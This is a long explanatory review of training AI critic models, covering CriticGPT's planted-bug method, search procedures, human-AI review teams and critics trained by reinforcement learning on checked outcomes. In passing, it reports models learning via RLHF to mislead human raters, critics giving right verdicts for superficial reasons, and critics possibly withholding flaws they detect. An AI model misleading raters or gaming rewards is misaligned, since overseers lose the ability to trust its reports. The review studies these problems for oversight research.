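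The same pool of labelers then had to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the critic model, sorted by predicted helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click. The assisted labelers listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries that the model itself had written, compared with 54% for labelers working alone.

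Some of the extra criticisms could have been bad ones that labelers accepted too easily. To check this, Saunders and colleagues used summaries that labelers had written to be misleading. Each writer recorded the flaw they had hidden, then judged the other labelers' critiques. This is the experiment in which the critic's help raised the share of hidden flaws found from 27% to 45%. The writers judged 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers', so the additional criticisms were about as good as the ones people found alone.

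This is evidence against the simplest form of inheritance, in which a critic trained on a pool's critiques gives that pool no new information. If one labeler has a 27% chance of finding a hidden flaw, two labelers whose misses are independent have a 47% chance of finding it together. The critic raised the rate to 45%, so it helped about as much as a second labeler would have. It seems to have caught flaws that labelers missed through lapses, as the averaging argument predicts for a model that learns from many people. The experiment had no group in which a second person helped instead of the model, so this comparison assumes that labelers' misses are independent.

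The result is weak evidence about blind spots, because the people who wrote the misleading summaries came from the same pool of labelers and could hide only flaws they had thought of. If the critic had named a flaw that no labeler would think of, a writer could have accepted it as valid, but nobody knew how many such flaws the summaries contained or how many the critic missed.

We also can't tell whether the critic helped most where labelers were weakest or simply wrote more of the kinds of critique they usually write, because we don't have a complete list of flaws by type. Most of the additional flaws that labelers found with the critic's help were minor, and most of its critiques concerned coverage, meaning relevant information that the summary had left out. Labelers also found more major and critical flaws, and more inaccuracies, but these increases were smaller.

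One randomly chosen example shows how repetitive the model's critiques could be. The model misspelled "principles" as "principals" in a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, then wrote eight critiques of the summary. After Saunders and colleagues removed duplicates, the remaining five were all about that word, and two proposed the wrong correction. Critiques like these can't alert a labeler to a mistake in what the summary claims about Pompeo.

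### Detecting a flaw and describing it

Because one model had learned both to judge summaries and to criticise them, Saunders and colleagues could test whether it detected flaws that it didn't describe. They had the model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways:

- **By judgement:** keep the answer that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- **By critique:** have the model criticise each answer, have a person rate how valid and severe each criticism is, and keep the answer with the less serious criticism.

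Suppose one of two summaries gives the wrong date. The model assigns that summary a high probability of being flawed, but its critique mentions only problems with the wording. Choosing by the model's judgement rules out the summary, but choosing by its critique may not. If this happens often, the answers chosen by judgement will be better on average, and the difference in quality measures the gap between detecting flaws and describing them.

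Judgement did better than critique on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models. Showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one helped, but critique still seemed to do worse than judgement.

This measure can err in both directions. When answers are chosen by critique, the person checking the criticism contributes to the choice, which can hide a gap on easy tasks. A model judging answers directly can also use clues that aren't flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler's answers tend to be poor. It would then appear to be withholding a criticism when it had none to make.

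McAleese and colleagues found that critics can describe bugs missed by a classifier trained to detect them, which is another reason not to treat a model's judgement as a measure of everything it could say. They trained classifiers to recognise programs with planted bugs. Among the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

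More recent studies look for the gap inside the model. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a simple classifier reading a model's internal states ranked a correct piece of reasoning above a wrong one 95% of the time. The model's stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for correct reasoning and 4.55 for wrong reasoning. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), classifiers also detected almost perfectly the errors inserted into the text that five models were reasoning from, but their signal didn't predict whether an error would reach the final answer.

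*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a direction in models' internal states that is linked to noticing errors. Shifting the models' internal states along that direction helped them detect their mistakes and solve more problems. These three studies concern models' own reasoning, so they make it plausible, but don't show, that critics reviewing other people's work leave out flaws they can detect.

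### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that reviews code written by ChatGPT, mostly in Python. McAleese and colleagues describe its training in these steps:

1. A contractor edits a program by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor tries an existing critic on the program three times. The critic should miss the bug at least once, though OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly.
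3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the program, three written by models and one based on their own description. They rate whether each critique names the planted bug, misses other serious problems, or includes trivial or invented ones, and how good it is overall.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

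The test against an existing critic favours bugs that the critic tends to miss. A bug passes if the critic misses it in at least one of three attempts, so a bug that the critic catches with probability c on each attempt passes with probability 1 − c³. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time passes 27% of the time, while one that it catches half the time passes 88% of the time. OpenAI also updated the critic twice while collecting data. Human reviews, by contrast, contain the most examples of flaws that reviewers already notice.

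Even if all three model-written critiques miss the bug, the reward model's training data still include one critique that identifies it, the contractor's own description. The reward model can therefore learn to score critiques of that kind higher. The critic benefits only if it also identifies such bugs occasionally during training.

### CriticGPT against human reviewers

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on new planted bugs and on natural bugs, which were mistakes by ChatGPT that a contractor had previously caught. For comparison, contractors from the same pool reviewed the programs without help. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code.

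CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than these contractors did, and so did ChatGPT, which was only prompted to act as a critic, not trained to. Other contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones 63% of the time on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the human critics did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries or because the bugs were hard. The human critics may have stopped looking too soon, as some journal reviewers do.

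A person had already caught every natural bug, so only the planted bugs could reveal human blind spots. But McAleese and colleagues don't give detection rates for each type of planted bug.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

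The critique didn't necessarily make people four times as good at finding problems, because the 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers, for example, 24% of those would be 6% of the total. In that case, it might only have directed people to problems that a second contractor would have found anyway. That would still save a lot of work, but it would help only with problems that human reviewers can find but sometimes miss.

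The planted bugs seem to have been essential. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unmodified code, the critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. They suspect the reward model was the cause, because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to. Unmodified programs also contain fewer serious bugs to learn from. GPT-4 scored this experiment without human evaluation, but the drop was severe.

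### Choosing between missed bugs and false alarms

Critics that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. After reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT made fewer false or trivial complaints than ChatGPT, but it could also be less thorough on naturally occurring bugs.

McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that runs when the critic writes a review. Each of CriticGPT's comments starts with a quotation from the program. The procedure inserts the symbols that open a quotation, so the critic has to pick some code and comment on it. It generates four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces another comment onto each. After four rounds it has 4 × (2 × 3 + 1), or 28, candidate critiques. It then chooses the one with the highest value of

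reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.5, and another has five comments and a score of 0.9. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique ranks higher, at 1.7 to 1.4. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one ranks higher, at 2.4 to 2.1. A developer can therefore change the balance between score and number of comments without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tested four settings, which gave averages of two to five comments per critique, and used the setting that averaged four comments for most results.

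Forcing the critic to write another comment helps if it has learned to stop early, but is less useful against a blind spot. The extra comment still depends on what the critic is inclined to write, and the reward model still helps decide which comments are kept. If neither gives any weight to a type of flaw, a larger bonus will mostly add complaints about other things.

### What changes when the rater knows the bug

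One program that CriticGPT reviewed was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also have opened a file in a folder called "/safedir-old". CriticGPT pointed out that someone could exploit this by giving a folder a similar name. A rater could easily miss the problem when reading the program, but can confirm it quickly after reading the critique.

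If all the critiques miss a serious bug, an ordinary rater may give a tidy critique the highest rating.

A rater who planted a bug already knows it is real and serious. They only have to recognise it in a critique, not find it themselves, and they can mark down any critique that omits it. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more about whether a critique included a known bug than about any other quality of the critique.

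Raters who know about the planted bug give the reward model a stronger signal. Suppose raters who don't know about the bug prefer the critique that names it 60% of the time, and raters who do know prefer it 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward advantage for naming the bug is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in the first case and ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, in the second. A small preference for confident wording could cancel the first advantage but not the second.

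Planting bugs thus prevents much of the harm that raters' blind spots could do, as long as the bugs include the types that raters would otherwise overlook. This technique doesn't require reinforcement learning. OpenAI had the contractors' descriptions of the planted bugs and could have trained a second critic to imitate them. That critic would have learned from reviews that always mention the planted bug, unlike the critics of papers and code that imitate ordinary reviews.

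McAleese and colleagues didn't train such a critic, or one that imitated ordinary code reviews. They compared CriticGPT with people and with versions of ChatGPT, so their results don't show how much of its improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from better examples. Training without planted bugs failed, which suggests that human ratings alone aren't enough.

### Bugs that people don't plant

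CriticGPT did better on planted bugs than its results on natural bugs would suggest. McAleese and colleagues explain that it learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. Reinforcement learning produced this blind spot, which came from the bugs contractors didn't think of or didn't choose to plant, rather than from what reviewers fail to notice in other people's code.

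People probably don't plant bugs evenly. According to *BugGen* (2025), a paper on hardware design, engineers who insert bugs by hand tend to choose the parts of a design they know best, which already have the most checks. If the same is true of software, planted bugs will be concentrated where human reviewers are already strong.

Language models have a similar problem when they plant bugs. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked a coding agent to insert bugs on purpose. Most of these bugs involved either faulty tracking of stored information or mistakes about whether two parts of a program share the same data. They then asked the agent to add new features and kept the cases where it broke something by accident. These accidental bugs were spread more evenly across types, much like bugs in real projects. They were also harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of them, compared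 with 55% of the deliberate ones.

A collection of planted bugs can therefore have an unnatural mix of types even if each bug looks natural. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, experts couldn't tell planted bugs from natural ones, but they judged the bugs one at a time, so the result doesn't rule out a skewed mix. Before training a critic on planted bugs, developers should compare the mix of types with that of bugs found by users, and add accidental bugs of any type that is scarce.

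McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant more realistic bugs. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a system that does this by rewarding one agent for inserting valid bugs that another agent can fix some of the time. The system also turns failed repairs into new bugs. But it trains an agent to fix bugs, and the paper doesn't test whether a critic trained this way would have fewer blind spots.

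Some bugs are also hard to plant or describe in this format. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, acknowledges that the work focused on errors a critic can point out in one place. Real mistakes may be spread across several parts of an answer. A paper whose conclusion contradicts its table has this kind of flaw, since neither passage is wrong when read alone.

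### Claims that raters can't check

Knowing about the planted bug doesn't help a rater judge comments about anything else. Suppose a critique identifies that bug and also contains a correct warning that the program will fail when two users save a file at the same moment. A rater who doesn't understand the warning may mark it as an invented problem and prefer a critique without it. The reward then trains the critic to omit a true criticism, even though the rater could check the comment about the planted bug.

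Raters can also be too generous. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested the effect of using reinforcement learning to optimise a model's answers for human approval. People accepted 41% of wrong answers to reading questions before training and 65% afterwards. For programming, the share rose from 30% to 48%. The models in that study wrote answers, not critiques, but training a critic on ratings similarly rewards it for making weak criticisms sound convincing.

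Some bugs were too hard for the critic. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one correct and one wrong, and 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. Critiques didn't help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had drawn many samples from ChatGPT to get a correct solution but had the critic write only one critique of each solution. Better ratings wouldn't have solved this problem, because the critic wasn't finding the bugs.

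### People and critics working together

OpenAI also tested teams in which a contractor started with CriticGPT's review and could delete, edit or add comments. The teams wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and other contractors preferred the teams' reviews about 60% of the time. The teams' reviews also included fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own.

However, the teams weren't more thorough than CriticGPT alone. Contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any, which improved the critic's precision but did little for its recall. The teams would therefore usually have missed any bug that CriticGPT missed.

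Evidence from other kinds of help supports this. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe or deceptive behaviour by AI systems. People working alone, with three votes per question, were right on 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong. When they saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, this fell to 20.6%. Accuracy over all questions barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

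With a different kind of help from Gemini, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but people's accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause, and the help didn't consist of critiques. Still, overall accuracy can rise while people, who are there to correct the model's mistakes, correct fewer of them.

The way a developer presents the critic's output may affect how much reviewers rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts relied too much on a model when they saw its verdict together with its evidence or its confidence. Showing them two opposing arguments seemed to reduce this overreliance.

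### From CriticGPT to deployed reviewers

OpenAI later trained a code reviewer for everyday use as part of its Codex models. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as unsuitable for deployment because it was designed for simpler tasks. The newer reviewer can read the whole project and run code, which helped it catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

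Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall, because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want a comment only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

Suppose missing a real bug does 10 units of harm, checking a comment does 1, and a false alarm does another 4. The critic should then comment only if it estimates at least a 36% chance that the bug is real. If its estimate for a certain type of bug never exceeds 25%, it will never report that type, even though a quarter of the bugs it suspects are real. The rule makes sense for each comment, but it can create a blind spot that doesn't come from human reviewers. Developers can reduce this blind spot by giving more weight to catching that type of bug, or by giving the critic tools that make its estimates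 more certain.

Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on problems that people had already confirmed, so it wouldn't show whether the critic misses bugs that people also miss. They acknowledge this limit.

### Rewarding a match with human critiques

Other developers have brought human critiques back into reinforcement learning. Their models compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better one. Rewarding only the choice is risky, because with just two options a model can easily be right for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even in leading models.

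They therefore add a bonus when the choice is correct and the critique's main points match a human critique with an F1 above 0.5. The bonus improved the models' choices, but it again treats the human list as the correct answer. Suppose a person names two flaws, and the model names those two plus four other real flaws. The model's precision against the human list is 2/6 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is exactly 0.5 and it gets no bonus. If it names only the first two, it gets the full bonus. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to identify flawed critiques, so some of the 20–30% may have been sound critiques that made different points.

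Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques more flexibly by training a model to turn them into a checklist of points that a good critique should cover. If a critique covers m points correctly, misses u and gets e wrong, its score is 2m / (2m + u + 2e). Criticisms outside the checklist don't affect the score, so if the human found two flaws, a critique that names both and four others gets full marks.

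This removes the penalty for noticing more than the human did but adds no reward for it. The checklist model learns from 12,000 examples with human critiques, then writes checklists for another 48,000 without them, which could spread the original reviewers' omissions to new material. Further training rewards the model when critiques with the correct choice score higher on its checklists, so it could learn to include points that people left out. A developer could test this by planting flaws that the human critiques rarely mention and counting how often they appear in the checklists.

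## Training critics on checked outcomes

A program can check the final answer to a maths problem against the right one, so a developer can reward a critic of maths solutions without asking a person, or a model of a person, whether the critique is good. If reviewers' habits reach a critic through their reviews and ratings, this kind of reward should keep most of them out. But it has gaps, and the critic has usually been trained by imitation first.

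### Rewarding the verdict and the correction

Let correct(y) be 1 if solution y has the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The verdict reward pays a critic for judging the solution correctly:

R_verdict = 1 if the critique's verdict on y matches correct(y), otherwise 0

For the refinement reward, a second model, the solver, reads the critique and revises its solution m times. The reward is the share of revisions y′ that are right:

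R_refine = (1/m) Σ correct(y′_i)

Suppose a coat costs £40 after a 20% discount, and the problem asks for the original price. The solver adds 20% to £40 and answers £48. The right answer is £50, because £40 is 80% of the original price.

One critique rejects the solution because the discount applies to the original price, not the sale price. Another rejects it for rounding too early, which the solution didn't do. Both earn a verdict reward of 1 because the solution is wrong. If the solver then writes eight revisions with each critique, perhaps six reach the correct answer of £50 after the sound critique and one does after the invented one. The refinement rewards are then 0.75 and 0.125. A critique that approves the wrong answer of £48 earns no verdict reward, and no refinement reward either if the solver keeps that answer.

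The refinement reward also tests the explanation only indirectly, because a strong solver might find its own mistake after any critique that reports one, whatever the explanation.

### Why Critique-RL starts with the verdict

*Critique-RL* reports that the refinement reward trained poor critics when used alone. The critic became too cautious, rarely turning right answers into wrong ones but doing little to fix wrong ones. Another version of the reward gave 1 for fixing a wrong answer and 0.2 for leaving a right one right, and that made the critic too aggressive. In both cases, the critic got better at judging one kind of solution, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

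Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and a critic can't tell which. If it objects to everything, the solver fixes 30% of its wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones. That leaves 78% of answers right, against 80% if the critic approves everything, so approving earns more under the plain refinement reward. Under the other version, objecting earns 0.06 × 1 + 0.72 × 0.2, or about 0.20, while approving earns 0.80 × 0.2, or 0.16, so the same critic should object every time. Neither reward gives the critic much incentive to learn which solutions are wrong.

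Critique-RL therefore trains in two stages. The first uses only the verdict reward. The second uses the refinement reward plus 0.2 times the verdict reward, with a penalty for moving away from the first-stage critic.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, a solver with about 3 billion parameters got 36.9% right alone, 44.2% after revising with a fine-tuned critic's help, and 48.6% with the Critique-RL critic's help. The fine-tuned critic's verdicts were right 66.5% of the time, and the Critique-RL critic's were right 82.8% of the time. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the fine-tuned critic lowered the solver's accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%, while the Critique-RL critic raised it to 56.7%.

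The fine-tuned critic had learned from 6,000 critiques by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model of its own size. The researchers had filtered these by whether they led to correct revisions, so even this baseline made some use of checked outcomes. An earlier reinforcement learning method, with a reward based only on refinement, reached 46.1% on MATH, and 69.3% of its verdicts were correct. Most of the improvement in verdicts therefore seems to come from rewarding them directly.

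### Right verdicts for poor reasons

A critic can also learn to give right verdicts without learning to explain them. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 14B model on about 10,000 critiques of maths solutions, written by a larger DeepSeek model and filtered to keep only those with the right verdict. On solutions to the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%. But its critiques hardly helped the solver, which got 14.4% of the problems right alone and 15.0% after using them to revise.

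Tang and colleagues read the critiques and found that some reached the right verdict through flawed or superficial reasoning. The advice in the critiques often identified the error without explaining how to fix it, or just restated the problem. The filter could not prevent this, since a critique that mistakenly blamed rounding for the wrong coat price would still pass.

The 80.6% may also be less impressive than it looks. The solver got only 14.4% of the problems right, so if the test used a representative sample of its solutions, a critic that rejected all of them would have been correct about 86% of the time.

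Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with the verdict reward for 600 steps and both rewards for another 300. In their version, a critique can earn the refinement reward only if the solution is wrong and the critique rejects it. The solver's accuracy after revision rose to 18.5% after the first stage and 21.2% after the second. When they continued with the verdict reward alone, accuracy reached 19.6%, so the refinement reward added only 1.6 points. When they repeated the training with a base model that already reasoned at length before answering, the refinement stage added 1.2 points on the 2025 AIME and nothing on two other sets of problems.

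Most of the gain thus came from a reward that is the same whether the critic's reasons are sound or invented. The critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, presumably because checking a solution in detail helps it get the verdict right. It also became better at finding the faulty step in a solution, although nobody had labelled individual steps for it. Its F1 on ProcessBench, which tests this skill, was 68.0, compared with 49.7 for the original model with a prompt. Outside maths, on coding and science questions, reinforcement learning improved on fine-tuning by less than two points.

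The verdict reward can also have the opposite effect. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would raise, lower or not change its score. They got the labels by running both versions of the program. One 9B critic had no set format for its reasoning, while another had to compare the two versions on every item of a fixed list of criteria before giving its verdict.

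After fine-tuning, the two critics were about equally accurate, at 54.6% and 55.6%. Reinforcement learning on the verdict then lowered the free-form critic's accuracy to 40.3% and raised the other's to 60.7%. Bai and colleagues saw the free-form critic's analyses get shorter and the critic start taking superficial shortcuts. Much like the questions that Chauvin and colleagues' beginners had to answer, the criteria kept the other critic from skipping a check. But another model, Claude Opus 4.8, had written the list of criteria, and nothing forced the critic to check for flaws that weren't on it.

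Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the fine-tuning critiques. It first made eight unaided attempts to predict each outcome. If all eight failed, the researchers ruled out its most common wrong answer and let it try again. This also failed for 24% of the examples, so the researchers told Gemini the outcome and had it write reasoning to fit. Some critiques are therefore after-the-fact explanations, and training on them may be another way for a critic to learn right verdicts with poor reasons. Both fine-tuned critics were still more accurate than Gemini, which scored 46.6%, because the known outcomes had corrected Gemini's verdicts in the critiques they were trained on.

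### Using a judge where there is no answer key

Summaries and conversations have no answer key, so RCO, the method described in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, uses a judge model instead. Each critique leads to five revised answers, and the judge compares each one with the original twice, switching the order in which the two appear. The critique's reward is the share of these ten comparisons that the revisions win, with ties counting as half. For example, seven wins, one tie and two losses would give a reward of 0.75.

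This reward depends on a model's opinion, so it isn't strictly a checked reward, but the model judges the revised answer rather than the critique. If a critique points out a flaw that the judge doesn't detect or give weight to, fixing that flaw won't help the revised answer win comparisons.

The RCO experiments don't include a critic fine-tuned on the same material. The nearest baselines are AUTO-J and UltraCM, two critics that had already learned from GPT-4's critiques. With GPT-4 as the judge, RCO raised the win rate of revisions from 69.7% to 78.8% for AUTO-J and from 63.6% to 78.8% for UltraCM. Accuracy after revising with AUTO-J's help also rose from 41.9% to 63.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, so the improvement wasn't limited to a judge's preferences.

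The researchers also trained critics on a model's preferences between critiques, which is closer to how OpenAI trained CriticGPT. Human evaluators liked these critiques better than those of two untrained models, but the revised answers were about equally good. The preference-trained critic tended to analyse an answer thoroughly but give vague suggestions. Raters can evidently favour thoroughness that doesn't help anyone fix the answer.

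### A critic for misread tables

A developer can also apply the verdict reward to a specific kind of flaw. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, studied answers in which a model copies the wrong value from a table or leaves out a row it needs. They trained a 4B critic to decide whether a passage contains such an error. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the 2,000 judgements for fine-tuning and labelled another 5,712 examples for reinforcement learning.

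The critic's F1 rose from 69.5 before training to 78.2 after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. There is no score for fine-tuning alone, so we can't tell how much reinforcement learning added. The researchers couldn't skip fine-tuning because without it the critic produced malformed output.

The labels here are judgements by another model, Claude, so a reward based on them teaches the critic to overlook whatever Claude overlooks. For example, Claude accepted an answer that gave the Soviet Union seven silver medals, when the seven were gold, until the researchers showed it the right answer. When Claude was given the right answers, its judgements were about 93% accurate in a human check of 100 cases.

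### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

| Critic | Who wrote the fine-tuning critiques | Measure | Fine-tuned | After training on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-RL (3B) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Right answers after revision, MATH | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| RefCritic (14B) | A 32B DeepSeek model | Right answers after revision, AIME 2025 | 15.0% | 21.2% |
| Idea critic (9B) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Right verdicts on three outcomes | 55.6% | 60.7% |
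| RCO, from AUTO-J (13B) | GPT-4 | Comparisons won by revised answers | 69.7% | 78.8% |
| Table critic (4B) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | F1 for misread or omitted values | Not reported | 78.2 |

In every case, a model wrote the fine-tuning critiques, so the results compare training methods and don't isolate the blind spots of human reviewers. They do show that a critic can gain from this kind of reward even if it never imitated a person. That is a reason not to treat ProReviewer's gains as proof that reinforcement learning undid its reviewers' omissions.

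The comparisons also give reinforcement learning an advantage, because it was added after fine-tuning and used additional labelled data. Bai and colleagues' critics, for example, were trained on about 11,000 examples during fine-tuning and another 15,500 during reinforcement learning. A critic fine-tuned on all 26,500 might have closed some of the gap.

Reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee a large gain. *ReCrit* (2026) reports experiments in which a 4B model revised its answers to science questions after criticism. The model's average accuracy was 38.2% without training, 39.1% after fine-tuning and 40.5% after a standard form of reinforcement learning. It reached 51.5% only when the reward depended on how criticism changed the answer, so the choice of reward affected accuracy far more than the switch to reinforcement learning did.

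### Blind spots that the reward creates

A reward based on the final answer gives a critic little reason to report flaws that leave the answer unchanged, and such flaws are common. Yang and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B misread or omitted a value in a general set of table questions, its final answer was still right 47% of the time. For true-or-false claims about scientific tables, the figure was 66%. In one case, the model copied 0.714 as 0.704 but still correctly concluded that 0.763 was higher.

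Suppose a critic notices the miscopied number and rejects the solution. It gets no verdict reward, because the answer is right, while a critic that approves the solution gets a reward of 1. The refinement reward doesn't help, because in RefCritic it is always zero when the original answer is right, and in Critique-RL both critics get the same reward as long as the revised answer stays right.

Something similar seems to happen to models that solve problems. Yang and colleagues tested a 7B model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on table tasks. Its accuracy rose from 43.3% before training to 76.1% after, but the share of its responses that misread or omitted table values also rose slightly, from 17.6% to 19.3%.

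When a code critic's reward depends on test results, it doesn't account for bugs the tests miss. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model that judges the work of coding agents. For 91.3% of its training data, the only label is whether the code passed its unit tests, which are short programs that check particular behaviours. If a patch passes them all but crashes on an empty list, a critic that rejects it for that reason loses the reward. All 55 of the wrong Django patches in Shen and colleagues' study had passed a benchmark's tests, so a critic trained on that benchmark's results would have learned to approve them.

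A critic earns a reward for reporting an omission only if the omission affects the outcome. Leaving a row out of a total usually changes the answer, so a critic can learn to report it. Omitting allocation concealment from a trial report doesn't change any answer that a program could check. A judge model might give a higher score to a revised report that describes the concealment, but the model revising the report has no information about how the hospital allocated its patients. It might invent a description, and the critic would then earn a reward for prompting a fabrication.

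Some qualities have no known label. Bai and colleagues' labels, for example, record whether an idea raised a score, not whether it was new. A developer could ask a judge model to rate novelty, but the critic would then learn the judge's standard of novelty. Whether a paper's conclusion goes too far is also often a matter of judgement, although planted errors can supply labels for clear cases.

### Flaws that the critic never tries to mention

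Even a reward that favors the right criticism can fail if the critic never makes that criticism. Several of these projects use GRPO, an algorithm in which the critic writes a group of critiques of the same work and training compares each critique's score with the group's average. If no critique in the group mentions a certain flaw, the comparison can't show that mentioning it would have raised the score.

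RefCritic was trained for 900 steps, each with 128 solutions and eight critiques per solution, or about 920,000 critiques in all. Suppose 1% of the solutions contain a certain flaw, and after imitation training the critic mentions it in one of every 1,000 critiques of such solutions. At that rate, about nine of the 9,200 critiques of flawed solutions would mention it. That might be enough for the critic to learn to look for the flaw, because each rewarded mention makes the next more likely. If the critic starts at one in 100,000, it will probably never mention the flaw during training, so there will be no mentions to reward.

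The penalty for moving away from the starting model need not prevent a critic from learning to mention a flaw. Critique-RL sets the penalty's strength at 0.01. At that strength, if mentioning the flaw raises the reward by 1, a critic with the best balance between reward and penalty would mention it almost every time, however rarely the starting model did. But training can move the critic towards that balance only after the critic has happened to make the criticism.

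Nobody appears to have tested this on critics that start from human reviews. The closest evidence is *Beyond Corrected Actions*, in which Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to handle customers' requests to an airline and a shop. They ran the same reinforcement learning from three starting points. A model that had first imitated a stronger model's successful conversations earned more reward during training than the untrained model, but did no better on new tasks. A model that had first learned to explain and correct its own mistakes beat both by about five points.

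Zeng and colleagues suspect that imitation taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then amplified. A critic first trained on human reviews might likewise earn more reward by getting better at making reviewers' usual complaints. But their evidence comes from one model in one setting, and that model wasn't a critic.

A developer could add examples of the missing criticism before reinforcement learning begins, and might not need many. Suppose 500 of 10,000 training examples contain a flaw that no reviewer mentioned. In the idealised calculation for imitation, rewriting 15 of those 500 reviews to mention the flaw would raise the rate at which the critic mentions it from zero to 3%. About one in five groups of eight critiques would then include a mention, and reinforcement learning could raise the rate from there.

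Whoever writes the example critiques should know where the flaw is. When Zeng and colleagues hid the reference solutions and grading criteria from the model that wrote their critiques, the success rate of the trained models fell by 7.5 points on average. Simplifying that model's instructions had a smaller effect.

Natural flaws are probably better training examples than planted ones. Yang and colleagues trained a second table critic on errors that a program had inserted. It improved on material close to its training data but got worse on financial tables and on answers by a different type of model. The researchers had kept only inserted errors that changed the final answer, so this critic also had no inserted examples of harmless misreadings.

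Adding training examples of a flaw won't help for long if the reward doesn't depend on catching it. A critic could learn from the examples to check for allocation concealment, then stop checking during reinforcement learning because doing so never increases its reward.

### What the model may already know

A good reply to all this is that, before any critique training, the critic was already trained on textbooks, bug reports, retraction notices and arguments about other people's mistakes. Further training on a few thousand reviews may make certain criticisms less common without nearly eliminating them. RefCritic's success at finding faulty steps without training on step labels fits this view, since the reward can hardly have taught it the mathematics.

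Before reinforcement learning begins, the developer can test how often the starting critic mentions a known flaw by having it write a few hundred critiques of work that contains the flaw. If the base model mentions the flaw and the imitation-trained critic doesn't, less imitation training may be a better remedy than more examples.

Research on weak critics also supports the reply. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 3.8B model criticised the answers of a 14B model, which then revised them. The critic only had to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a boundary case, not solve the problem. Revision raised the larger model's accuracy from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions. The experiment didn't test revision without a critique, so some of the gain may come from the second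 try alone.

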